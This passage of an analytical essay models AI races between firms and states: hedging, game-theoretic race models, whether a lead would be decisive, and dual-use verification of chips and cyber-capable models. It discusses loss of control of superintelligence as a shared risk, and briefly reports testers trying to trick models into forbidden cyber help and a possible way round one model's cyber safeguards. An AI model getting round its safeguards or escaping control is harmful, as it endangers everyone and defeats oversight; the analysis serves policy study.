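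People who fear a catastrophe often say that no price is too high to prevent it, and the formula partly supports them. If *L* is a million instead of a thousand, the cost of 2 is trivial. But the limit on *q* rises only from 0.6 percentage points to just under 1, because a larger loss also makes any increase in its probability more serious. For the gravest threats, the decision therefore depends almost entirely on how rivals react and how well the preparation works.

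The same example can be used to test Mueller's advice to wait. Suppose that rivals do not react, and that a party that waits can still buy full protection at the same price if warning comes in time. Waiting is then cheaper than preparing early only if warning comes in time in more than about 60 per cent of cases.

The formula counts only the losses of the party that prepares, so it leaves out Fabre's condition about third parties. A build-up might benefit its owner overall and still impose an unreasonable risk on a neighbour who meant no harm. Under Fabre's condition, the owner would then have no right to build.

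### What AI companies and governments insure against

Companies and governments spend on AI as a precaution against several threats. Companies may fear a blockade of Taiwan or a sudden advance by a rival. A government may worry that an adversary will build superintelligence first or unexpectedly find a military use for AI. It may also fear losing access to foreign AI systems that its economy has come to depend on.

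The test's results differ for a blockade and a rival's superintelligence. Spare chips would replace much of what a blockade cut off, so *r* is high for that threat, and the company does not need to stay ahead of anyone. Nobody knows what *r* is for a rival's superintelligence. A state might be able to defend itself with a slightly weaker system, but if the first state to build one could disable every other project, the only useful preparation would be to come first. Rivals would find that very hard to distinguish from an attempt to dominate them, so *q* would probably be large too.

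The probabilities are also much less certain than those of fires or shipwrecks, because there are no past cases to count. Friedman advises spending more in such situations on finding out how large the danger is. His warning about incentives applies here too, since the companies that know most about advanced AI also sell it, and they gain if governments think a rival is close behind.

### The cost of a hedge that earns money

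An army earns nothing in peacetime, so its whole cost counts as *c*, but a data centre can offset some of its cost by serving customers when there is no emergency. If a company pays 10 a year for spare chips and rents them out for 8, its standing cost is 2. If it would have bought the chips for its customers anyway, the hedge adds no cost.

The cost of an AI company's precautions is the cost of the capacity it would not have bought for commercial reasons, minus whatever that capacity earns. Comparing AI companies' capital spending in 2026 with their revenue does not show this. Capital spending includes the full price of buildings and equipment that will last for years, and most of what a company buys may be for customers it expects to have. If one firm owns the data centre and another sells the model, adding up their revenue can also count the same dollar twice, first when the customer pays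 the developer and again when the developer pays rent to the data centre's owner.

This cost can change quickly. If demand for AI slumps and the spare chips in the example earn only 3, the standing cost rises from 2 to 7, and preparation that averts an expected loss of 5 is no longer worthwhile. The hedge becomes most expensive when the company's other income is probably falling too. Rented-out chips are of no use in an emergency until the owner can get them back, so a long rental contract lowers both *c* and *r*.

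If the capacity earns more than it costs, *c* is negative and the company has a commercial reason to build. With a yearly profit of 1 in the illustration, building would be worthwhile until *q* reached 1.2 percentage points. But once *q* passes 1 point, the expected loss is higher than it was originally, so between 1 and 1.2 points the company gets richer while becoming less safe. Expense puts some limit on how large an army a cautious government will build, but it doesn't limit a hedge that makes a profit.

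### How long a lead protects its owner

A leading AI model protects its owner only until rivals overtake it, whereas a tank may serve for decades. Suppose, in the illustration, that a new model averts half the loss when it comes out and this protection halves every six months. Over a year it averts an average of about 27 per cent of the loss, which is worth 2.7 and still covers the cost of 2 if rivals do not react. If the protection halves every three months, the average falls to about 17 per cent, and the model is no longer worth its cost as insurance. Releasing a new model twice a year would restore the average to 27 per cent but double the cost.

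If a company can catch up within months, a rival's leap also does less damage, and Mueller's advice to wait becomes more attractive. The case for staying permanently at the frontier is strongest if catching up is slow, or if a brief lead is enough to do something irreversible. Companies give other reasons for staying there, including commercial ones, but for a party that cares only about insurance, staying is justified only if one of these two conditions holds.

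The parts of an AI capability also lose value at different speeds. A model may be out of date within a year, while a power supply, a building and an experienced team last longer and take longer to assemble. A party that wanted protection but didn't need the best model at all times could keep these ready and train a new model only when it had to.

### Keeping the option to build

States have tried something similar with nuclear weapons. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, define nuclear hedging as developing the capabilities needed to build nuclear weapons while choosing not to build them for now. They distinguish it from nuclear latency, which a country acquires unintentionally through peaceful or other military programmes. The most advanced form of hedging takes a state to the nuclear threshold, where it could produce at least one explosive device within roughly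 three to six months of deciding to.

Japan has been able to separate plutonium since the 1970s and could probably build nuclear weapons within months, though there is little public evidence that it is actively planning to. Iran went much further towards a deliberate weapons option by enriching uranium to 60 per cent. In 2024 a former head of its atomic energy organisation compared the programme to a car and said Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, each for its own purpose.

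According to Levite and Dalton, about thirty states explored nuclear weapons or the ability to build them quickly between the 1950s and the 1980s, and most stopped short of a bomb or reversed course. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite gives most of the credit to the United States for creating a political climate that encouraged restraint. Hedging of this kind therefore need not lead to an arms race, at least if a powerful state makes it worthwhile to stop.

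Even so, outsiders have often assumed the worst. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence estimates were too alarmist and overstated the desire for weapons in countries that had little or none. In the formula, a state can face a large *q* even if it never intends to build a weapon. Iran had not built one when the United States and Israel went to war with it. Levite and Dalton think that some states may conclude from the war that only finished weapons will protect them, while others may decide that even approaching the threshold is too dangerous.

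A company or government that hedged in this way with AI would keep chips, electricity and staff available but would not train the most powerful model it could. Most commercial AI capacity is closer to latency, because companies build it for customers and its military value is a by-product. An AI developer that holds back also gives up more than a state does in the nuclear case. Uranium enriched above 20 per cent has few legitimate peaceful uses, so a state that stops below that level gives up little income. An AI company that delays its best model loses sales, and its staff may lose skills they can learn only by training such models.

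AI development also has a less clear stopping point, because no step comparable to assembling a bomb marks when a system becomes powerful enough to give its owner a decisive lead. A developer that held back would also have to be able to train and deploy the missing model before a rival's lead became permanent. If the rival could secure a lasting advantage within weeks and the model took months to prepare, the option to build it would give no protection unless the developer had already used it.

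## How shared accident risk changes the incentive to race

A developer that decides it cannot hold back faces a danger that ordinary arms-race models leave out. In those models, a state's weapons may bankrupt it or alarm its neighbours, but they never harm the state directly, as an AI system built in haste might. "Loss of control" means people can no longer constrain what a system does, even if it acts in ways nobody intended. If people lost control of a superintelligence, the country that won the race would suffer as badly as the country that lost.

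A shared danger gives even a selfish state a reason to hold back. That reason may be too weak, because a state that cuts corners on safety keeps the whole prize but bears only its share of the harm. And if a rival is already cutting corners, the disaster may happen whatever the state does. Four models published since 2016 address when the danger outweighs the prize.

### Skimping on safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first of these papers, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build a very powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so a team can improve its chances of winning by taking less care. According to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a team's choice depends on research capability, what the teams know about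 each other, and enmity, which is how much a team minds if a rival wins.

Enmity between teams can make cutting corners worthwhile, as a small example shows. A careful team has a 40 per cent chance of winning. By cutting corners it can raise this to 60 per cent, but if it wins that way there is a 15 per cent chance of disaster. Its rival is always careful. The team values a safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe win at *v*. The expected value of being careful is 0.4 + 0.6*v*, and that of cutting corners is 0.51 + 0.4*v*, so the team cuts corners if *v* is below 0.55. If it thinks its rival's victory would be nearly as good as its own, it has no reason to take the risk.

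The 2016 model's main result is that competition leads teams to skimp on safety, most of all when they are nearly tied. More competitors make the problem worse, and a smaller advantage for the winner reduces it.

The 2016 model's weakest assumption is that a disaster can be no worse than total defeat. Under this assumption, a team that hates its rival enough considers losing as bad as a disaster, so it accepts the risk of one. This may describe some bitter rivals, but it rules out a government that would rather lose to its enemy than see everyone die. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption and find outcomes that the 2016 model could not produce. Abraham and colleagues object that the 2016 model doesn't explain why the teams invest in the race at all.

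### Turning the case for racing against itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race: that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. They conclude that racing would be extremely dangerous because it risks war, loss of control and a concentration of power at home. War is a risk because a rival that expected the United States to gain this advantage might attack first. They take no position on how likely an accident is.

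A decisive advantage would make loss of control more harmful, because a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner. Loss of control would also be more likely, because a lead can be decisive only if AI improves too fast for rivals to catch up or interfere. At that pace, control methods that worked on one system may fail on a far more capable successor, and its developers will have little time to find new ones. Racing would increase the risk further by drawing money and staff away from research on control.

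A superintelligence that obeyed its owner could still threaten democracy. Whoever ran it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A project that moved quickly and in secret would give the public and its representatives little chance to prevent this. The United States might therefore lose the democracy it was racing to protect, even if it won.

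Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which would be equally bad for the United States whether China kept control or not. A government that cares only about survival will build, because 10 per cent is less than 20. If inspections brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent, the same government would hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma. Their argument doesn't require governments to put humanity first, as the physicist Arthur Compton did when he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind with an atomic test.

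The argument's greatest weakness is that the example counts safety as the only benefit of winning. A government that also wanted wealth and influence might accept a 10 per cent risk even if it knew that China would never build. Katzke and Futerman think that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or upheaval at home would make both states prefer mutual restraint. That does not follow without some estimate of how bad those outcomes would be compared with the benefits of winning.

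### Putting a value on coming first

Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND include that prize in their model. It has two identical countries, one of which will be the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other receives *B*.

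If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. And if either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. A country whose rival keeps to the baseline therefore gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

When this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is larger than the left side, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, and coming first is worth 60 more than coming second, so the break-even cost is 12. If coming second were worth 80, the break-even cost would be 4.

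The weakest assumption here is that a second racer adds no danger. Once one country accelerates, both will incur *c*, so the other can accelerate without adding to that loss. Mutual racing therefore remains stable however large *c* is. Even if acceleration made extinction certain, no country in this model would hold back alone. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if two racers were more dangerous than one.

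They also study a version in which the countries invest round after round until AGI arrives, earning money from ordinary AI in the meantime. If each country must keep one pace throughout, restraint is easiest to sustain when it pays better than racing during those rounds. It seems doubtful that restraint would pay better, because a country that moves faster will often have better products to sell. If a country racing alone earned 2 more per round in the example, and AGI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, *c* would have to exceed 30 rather than 12 to keep both countries at the baseline.

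Countries that can respond to each other may do better. Each could promise to keep to the baseline unless the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. In the example, suppose *c* is 7, which is too small to prevent a prisoner's dilemma if the game is played only once. Suppose also that each country earns 3 per round if both keep to the baseline and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 5.

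| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Value of restraint minus value of cheating | Does restraint last? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.1 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.5 | Barely |
| 70% | −1.9 | No |

The threat of retaliation deters developers from cheating while AGI seems far off, because a developer that cheats expects many rounds of lower income. It stops deterring them when AGI seems close, because the race may end before anyone can retaliate.

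### Four worlds

In a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The model allows for one state being ahead of the other, and for disaster being much worse than defeat. Four variables determine what the states do.

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead in computing power, research and wealth.
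- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, if the loser does just as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of disaster, *C*, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a disaster is worth −*C* to both states.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how much the result depends on chance rather than on the gap.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state improves its chances by racing while its rival pauses. If the two are equal and σ is 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 per cent. The chance of disaster is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

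Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. In one, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale, though median estimates for human extinction are usually around 5 per cent. Fifteen per cent is a reasonable guess, but the surveys covered the dangers of advanced AI in general. The figure in the model should be the extra danger from racing instead of pausing, which may be larger or smaller.

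The possible outcomes fall into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. Trust is a trust dilemma. In Subversion the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it has no other way to catch up.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give the following results for a contest in which the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1.

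| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Low cost of disaster | Middling cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no gap) | Both race if *C* is below 1.6 | Trust dilemma | Both pause if *C* is above 8.9 |
| 73% | Both race if *C* is below 2.8 | Trust dilemma | Both pause if *C* is above 4.3 |
| 95% | Only the laggard races if *C* is below 3.9 | – | Both pause if *C* is above 3.9 |

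In the bottom row, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5 to 18 per cent, but the leader would rather accept this than run its own 15 per cent risk of disaster. A small gap can be worse than no gap. When *C* is 2, equal states can both pause if they trust each other, but in the middle row the laggard races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too.

A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier. For equal states, reducing *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing improves a state's chances less when luck matters more.

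The model's weakest assumption is that when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so with no risk. Roussel and colleagues call this a moratorium, but it is really a careful race. A pause that only reduced the danger would be worth less to both states, and a permanent ban would deny both the prize. The model also has no outcome in which nobody succeeds, although they describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

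Rendall and colleagues argue that a real moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear a disaster. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year. But states can fear a disaster and still value victory more. They quote President Trump, who said more recently, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

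### A simplified case

A simpler example illustrates the arithmetic, though its thresholds are not those of Roussel and colleagues. In it, two equal states value winning at 1, losing safely at 0 and a disaster at −*C*. Each state that races adds an independent 15 per cent chance of disaster. If only one races, it wins unless there is a disaster.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
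| **State races** | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.36 − 0.28*C* |

If both race, they have a 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 per cent, chance of avoiding disaster and a 28 per cent chance of disaster. If they avoid it, each has an even chance of winning, which gives the 0.36 in the last cell.

Against a rival that pauses, racing is better if 0.85 − 0.15*C* is more than 0.5, so *C* must be below about 2.33. Against a rival that races, the threshold is about 2.83. It is higher because the rival has already created some of the danger, and a state that pauses has no chance of winning. The next table shows one value of *C* from each range.

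| *C* | Both pause | Race alone | Pause while rival races | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.08 | Prisoner's dilemma: racing is always better |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.33 | Trust dilemma |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.75 | Pausing is always better |

Trust matters only when *C* is between 2.33 and 2.83. When *C* is 2.5, a state should pause only if it is at least 63 per cent sure that its rival will too, compared with 11 per cent in Katzke and Futerman's table. Above 2.83, a state should pause even without a treaty or any trust in its rival.

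A government would therefore pause if it thought extinction was even three times as bad as victory was good. But *C* measures how much worse a disaster is than defeat, and some leaders may see little difference. For a leader who thought defeat was as bad as extinction, *C* would be zero. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

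The thresholds also depend on how risky racing is. If safety research cut each racer's risk from 15 to 10 per cent, the thresholds would rise to 4 and 4.5. Two states with *C* at 3 would both pause at the higher risk, with no chance of disaster, but at the lower risk they would both race, with a combined risk of 19 per cent. Partial progress on safety can therefore make a disaster more likely if states then decide that racing is worth the risk.

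The loser's payoff matters just as much. If losing safely is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the thresholds fall to about 0.67 and 0.92, and mutual restraint is worth 0.75 to each state. A state that raced alone could then gain at most 0.10 more than it would get from mutual restraint, down from 0.35, and would still face the same risk of disaster.

### Whether winning would be decisive

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is among the best-known works to argue that the first project to build a superintelligence could take over the world. The usual argument is that AI systems capable of doing AI research would build better systems, which would do the research better still, in a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. A six-month lead would be decisive only if progress were very fast. It would make a country's AI 64 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubled every month, but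 only about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubled every year.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks superintelligence would give an advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and that it might even overcome an enemy's nuclear deterrent, for example by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making an impenetrable missile defence possible. He also argues that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its AI safe.

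Roussel and colleagues' formulas give some support to that last claim. If the leader has a 95 per cent chance of winning and pauses while the laggard races, the overall risk of disaster is under 3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race. But the leader must pause, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would have the aims its makers intended. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not attack before the United States succeeded, and that China would then give in to American pressure or fall with acceptable losses.

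Fearon disputes the military premise in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear power can destroy cities without defeating an army first, so even a weak one is very dangerous to invade. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and nuclear crises to auctions, which go to the side willing to run the greater risk. An economic boom driven by AI would not change how nuclear crises are decided.

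To escape this situation, a country would need to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles, and nobody could test its thousands of steps together beforehand. Even if each of 100 hidden weapons had an independent 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying them all would be only 37 per cent. The enemy could also add decoys or disconnect its command systems from outside networks.

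A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because an enemy could smuggle bombs into the country or deliver them by sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defences.

Fearon concedes that an AI that could control people's minds might defeat all these countermeasures, though he considers this fanciful. He also concedes that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that countries might respond to weaker deterrents with expensive and dangerous build-ups. His argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, and he says he has no considered view on whether AI systems might themselves become a threat. He therefore gives reasons to lower the winner's advantage, but not *C*.

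Rendall and colleagues reply that people may be no better at predicting how a superintelligence would disarm a nuclear power than gorillas would be at predicting how humans could defeat them. They object in particular to Fearon's doubts about defining something nobody can yet conceive of. They point out that viruses were once hard to imagine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

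This is a fair answer to anyone who rules out a decisive advantage altogether, but it doesn't show that one is likely. Fearon had already argued that if people may imagine an AI with any power that physics allows, no defence can ever be good enough, and racing for such power would make little sense because no government could be trusted with it. He prefers to start from limits that even a superintelligence would face, such as being unable to predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in private.

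Fearon's strongest point is that the defender can respond. It is weakest if AI advances too quickly for the defender to do so, as it would in an intelligence explosion. Even then, an attacker with a brilliant weapon design would need time to build factories and supply chains and to train forces. A cyberattack on an enemy's command systems could come much sooner, but Fearon expects its effects to be temporary unless the attacker follows it with physical strikes.

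Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also co-wrote Rendall's paper, challenged the premise on different grounds in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that spies could make any lead short-lived. A trained AI model is essentially a file of numbers called weights, and a thief who copies it does not have to repeat the training. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union, and that extreme security might deter the best researchers. Theft helps a country less if it lacks enough chips to run the stolen model on a large scale, and it may come too late if the lead becomes decisive within weeks.

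The evidence therefore suggests that *W* is well below 1 for a contest between two nuclear powers, unless progress is extraordinarily fast. Such states may not be readier to pause, however. As Katzke and Futerman argue, the rapid progress that would make a lead decisive would also make loss of control more likely, so slower progress should make both less likely. In the simplified case, if losing safely is worth 0.5 and each racer's risk is only 5 per cent, the thresholds are 4 and 4.25, both higher than in the original case, where the loser got nothing and each racer's risk was 15 per cent. If *C* were 3, states that would have paused in the original case would now race.

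## Dual use: why a hedge is hard to tell from a product or a weapon

Whether a state should pause AI development often depends on whether its rival will, and it can't judge that without knowing what the rival is building. It can see the rival's data centres, chips and published models, but it has to guess whether they are a business, a precaution or preparation for an attack. The same difficulty arises with any dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses. Nearly every technology is dual-use to some degree, yet states have agreed to limit warships, missiles and nuclear materials.

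### Detection and disclosure

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe tried in 2023 to explain why some dual-use technologies are much harder to limit than others. They start from Jervis's idea of distinguishability, but ask whether an outsider can tell military use from civilian use rather than attack from defence. That depends on whether the military version looks different from the civilian one, is made differently or is kept in different places, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other.

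They add a second variable, integration, which is how many uses a technology has in the armed forces and the civilian economy. When distinguishability is low, inspectors must look closely to catch cheating. If integration is also high, a close look exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement, such as weak points in other weapons or a manufacturer's methods, so neither side will allow an inspection close enough to settle the doubt.

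| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to tell from civilian use** | Best prospects for limits. Example: long-range missiles since the early 1970s | Limits are possible if inspectors see little. Example: battleships between the wars |
| **Military use is hard to tell from civilian use** | Limits are possible if inspectors see a lot. Example: nuclear fuel | "Dead zone". Examples: satellites since the 1970s, drones, cyber weapons |

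Battleships had heavy guns and thick armour that no merchant ship carried, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not need inspections. But a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and only someone inside can check which it is doing. States accepted such inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 because an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the owner's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

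Missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart between the 1960s and the early 1970s. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch pads. American intelligence could now distinguish them, so the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the first treaty limiting such missiles followed. Relations had also improved and the two arsenals had become more equal, so the change in the rockets was probably only part of the reason for the treaty.

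The superpowers held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all of them failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1970s both armed forces and civilian businesses were coming to depend on satellites. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle banned as a weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban might reveal too much about American satellites. Hostility alone cannot explain the failures, because the same two governments signed missile treaties in 1979 and 1987.

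The evidence is limited because Vaynman and Volpe sorted the 24 technologies into the four boxes themselves, and only five fell in the dead zone. One of those was motor vehicles, which governments have had little reason to ban. Their theory also concerns formal agreements, and states sometimes hold back without one. But a government deciding whether to respond to a rival's build-up faces the same problem as a treaty inspector, usually with less access.

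### A weapons programme inside civilian research

The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. It bans germs and toxins held for hostile purposes but permits them for medicine and protection. Whether a laboratory is breaking the rules therefore depends largely on what its owners intend.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work was done in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories set up soon afterwards that officially served the civilian drug industry. The cover was credible because Biopreparat did make vaccines and medicines. A plant that grows microbes for a vaccine needs much of the same equipment, and many of the same people, as one that grows them for a weapon.

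Outsiders had suspicions but could not confirm them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

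Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, partly because the visits included private drug companies. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the convention, arguing that they would miss cheats while exposing trade secrets and American biodefence work. This is an example of the dead zone, where inspections reveal too much and still can't detect cheating reliably.

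The case also makes it harder for honest parties to be believed. A company that says its laboratory makes vaccines is giving the same explanation Biopreparat gave, so anyone who remembers the case will give it little weight.

### Data centres and chips

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They cannot test this directly with their data, which cover only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not components such as microprocessors. Applying their two variables to chips and data centres therefore extends the theory beyond the cases they studied.

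A large data centre is easy to spot, but its purpose is hard to tell from outside. One used to answer customers' questions looks much like one used to train a new model or analyse pictures for an air force. The operator can switch between these uses by loading different software, whereas converting a merchant ship into a warship takes months. A worried rival that sees a very large site will probably infer that the owner is training something more powerful than it has released.

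A record of what the chips had been running would be the best evidence against that inference. It would also expose customers' business, the developer's training methods and any military work on the site. A list of paying customers would be safer to share, but it would show only that some of the capacity was commercial.

Stored chips are even harder to interpret, because their owner is not yet using them for anything. But storing chips means giving up rental income while they lose value as better ones come out, so the owner must be preparing for something. That could be a cut in supply or a sudden burst of training for military AI.

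The rival's own policy affects which explanation is more likely. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Such restrictions give even a harmless Chinese company a good reason to stockpile.

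Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese buyer is preparing for military use, and that such a buyer would stockpile 80 per cent of the time. If a harmless buyer would stockpile only 10 per cent of the time, seeing a stockpile should raise the analyst's estimate to 67 per cent. If restrictions lead harmless buyers to stockpile 70 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise only to 22 per cent. Analysts who forget that restrictions cause stockpiling will be far too alarmed, but if they account for it, they will learn almost nothing from a stockpile, even when the buyer is dangerous.

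The size of a stockpile might help distinguish a hedge from a product or a weapon. A reserve large enough to replace a year's lost deliveries is consistent with fear of a blockade, but one several times larger needs another explanation. For others to make this comparison, the owner would have to publish its purchases and normal needs, which would also show an adversary exactly how long it could hold out.

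### One model as product, repair tool and weapon

The clearest examples of dual use in AI are models that are good at finding software flaws. Defenders and attackers start with the same search for flaws, whether they intend to repair them or use them to break in.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, states that the two models have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is on general sale. When its safeguards flag a cyber request as risky, they usually pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so customers get roughly the older model's capabilities on such tasks. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to people and organisations vetted by Anthropic. At its launch in September, this access covered the life sciences, with cyber work to follow. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product that searches companies' code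 for flaws and suggests repairs. The same weights are therefore used for a general assistant and a repair service, and an attacker who had them without safeguards could use them too.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. The model produced a working attack from already repaired flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so a real attack would be harder. In another test, on open-source software, the two models were about equally good at finding flaws, with some success in roughly 79 per cent of trials. But Mythos 5.1 reached the most serious level of exploitation on 17 targets, and Opus 5 on four. Anthropic still places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, though it says the model is getting closer to the upper one.

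Finding a flaw and exploiting it are therefore partly separate skills, and a developer can try to sell one without the other. Fable 5.1 lets customers search source code for flaws but blocks many requests that would help an attacker. This resembles the distinction between defence and offence that Jervis wanted, but it depends on the safeguards rather than the weights, so anyone who holds the weights can change it in moments.

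OpenAI similarly divided access to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, meaning it can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without a human directing each step. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the same model as the most capable the company had ever broadly deployed. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version helps with defensive work such as checking code but refuses advanced requests such as writing exploits. OpenAI gives selected testers access to the advanced functions and plans to extend it to more defenders later. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI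 backs up these refusals with further filters.

Foreign governments have reason to consider more than the public version. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, both restricted models, as risks to Chinese infrastructure. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* describe officials in Beijing who think models like Mythos could become offensive weapons, and who also ask why Anthropic won't let China use them for normal purposes. Both complaints are reasonable, because the model is a possible weapon and a useful product at the same time.

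The choice of who receives the less restricted version adds to the suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic planned to lift some of the safeguards on an earlier model, Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. A Chinese official cannot rule out that American intelligence agencies use the model for attacks, and a cautious one will assume that they can, although the plan does not show that they do.

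The American government did not fully trust the division either. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, an account of the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that Anthropic understood the concern to be a possible way round the safeguards on Fable 5's cyber abilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow. A hostile government is unlikely to accept these safeguards as proof of good intentions when a possible gap in them was enough for a friendly government to treat the product as a controlled technology.

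### What could correct the inference

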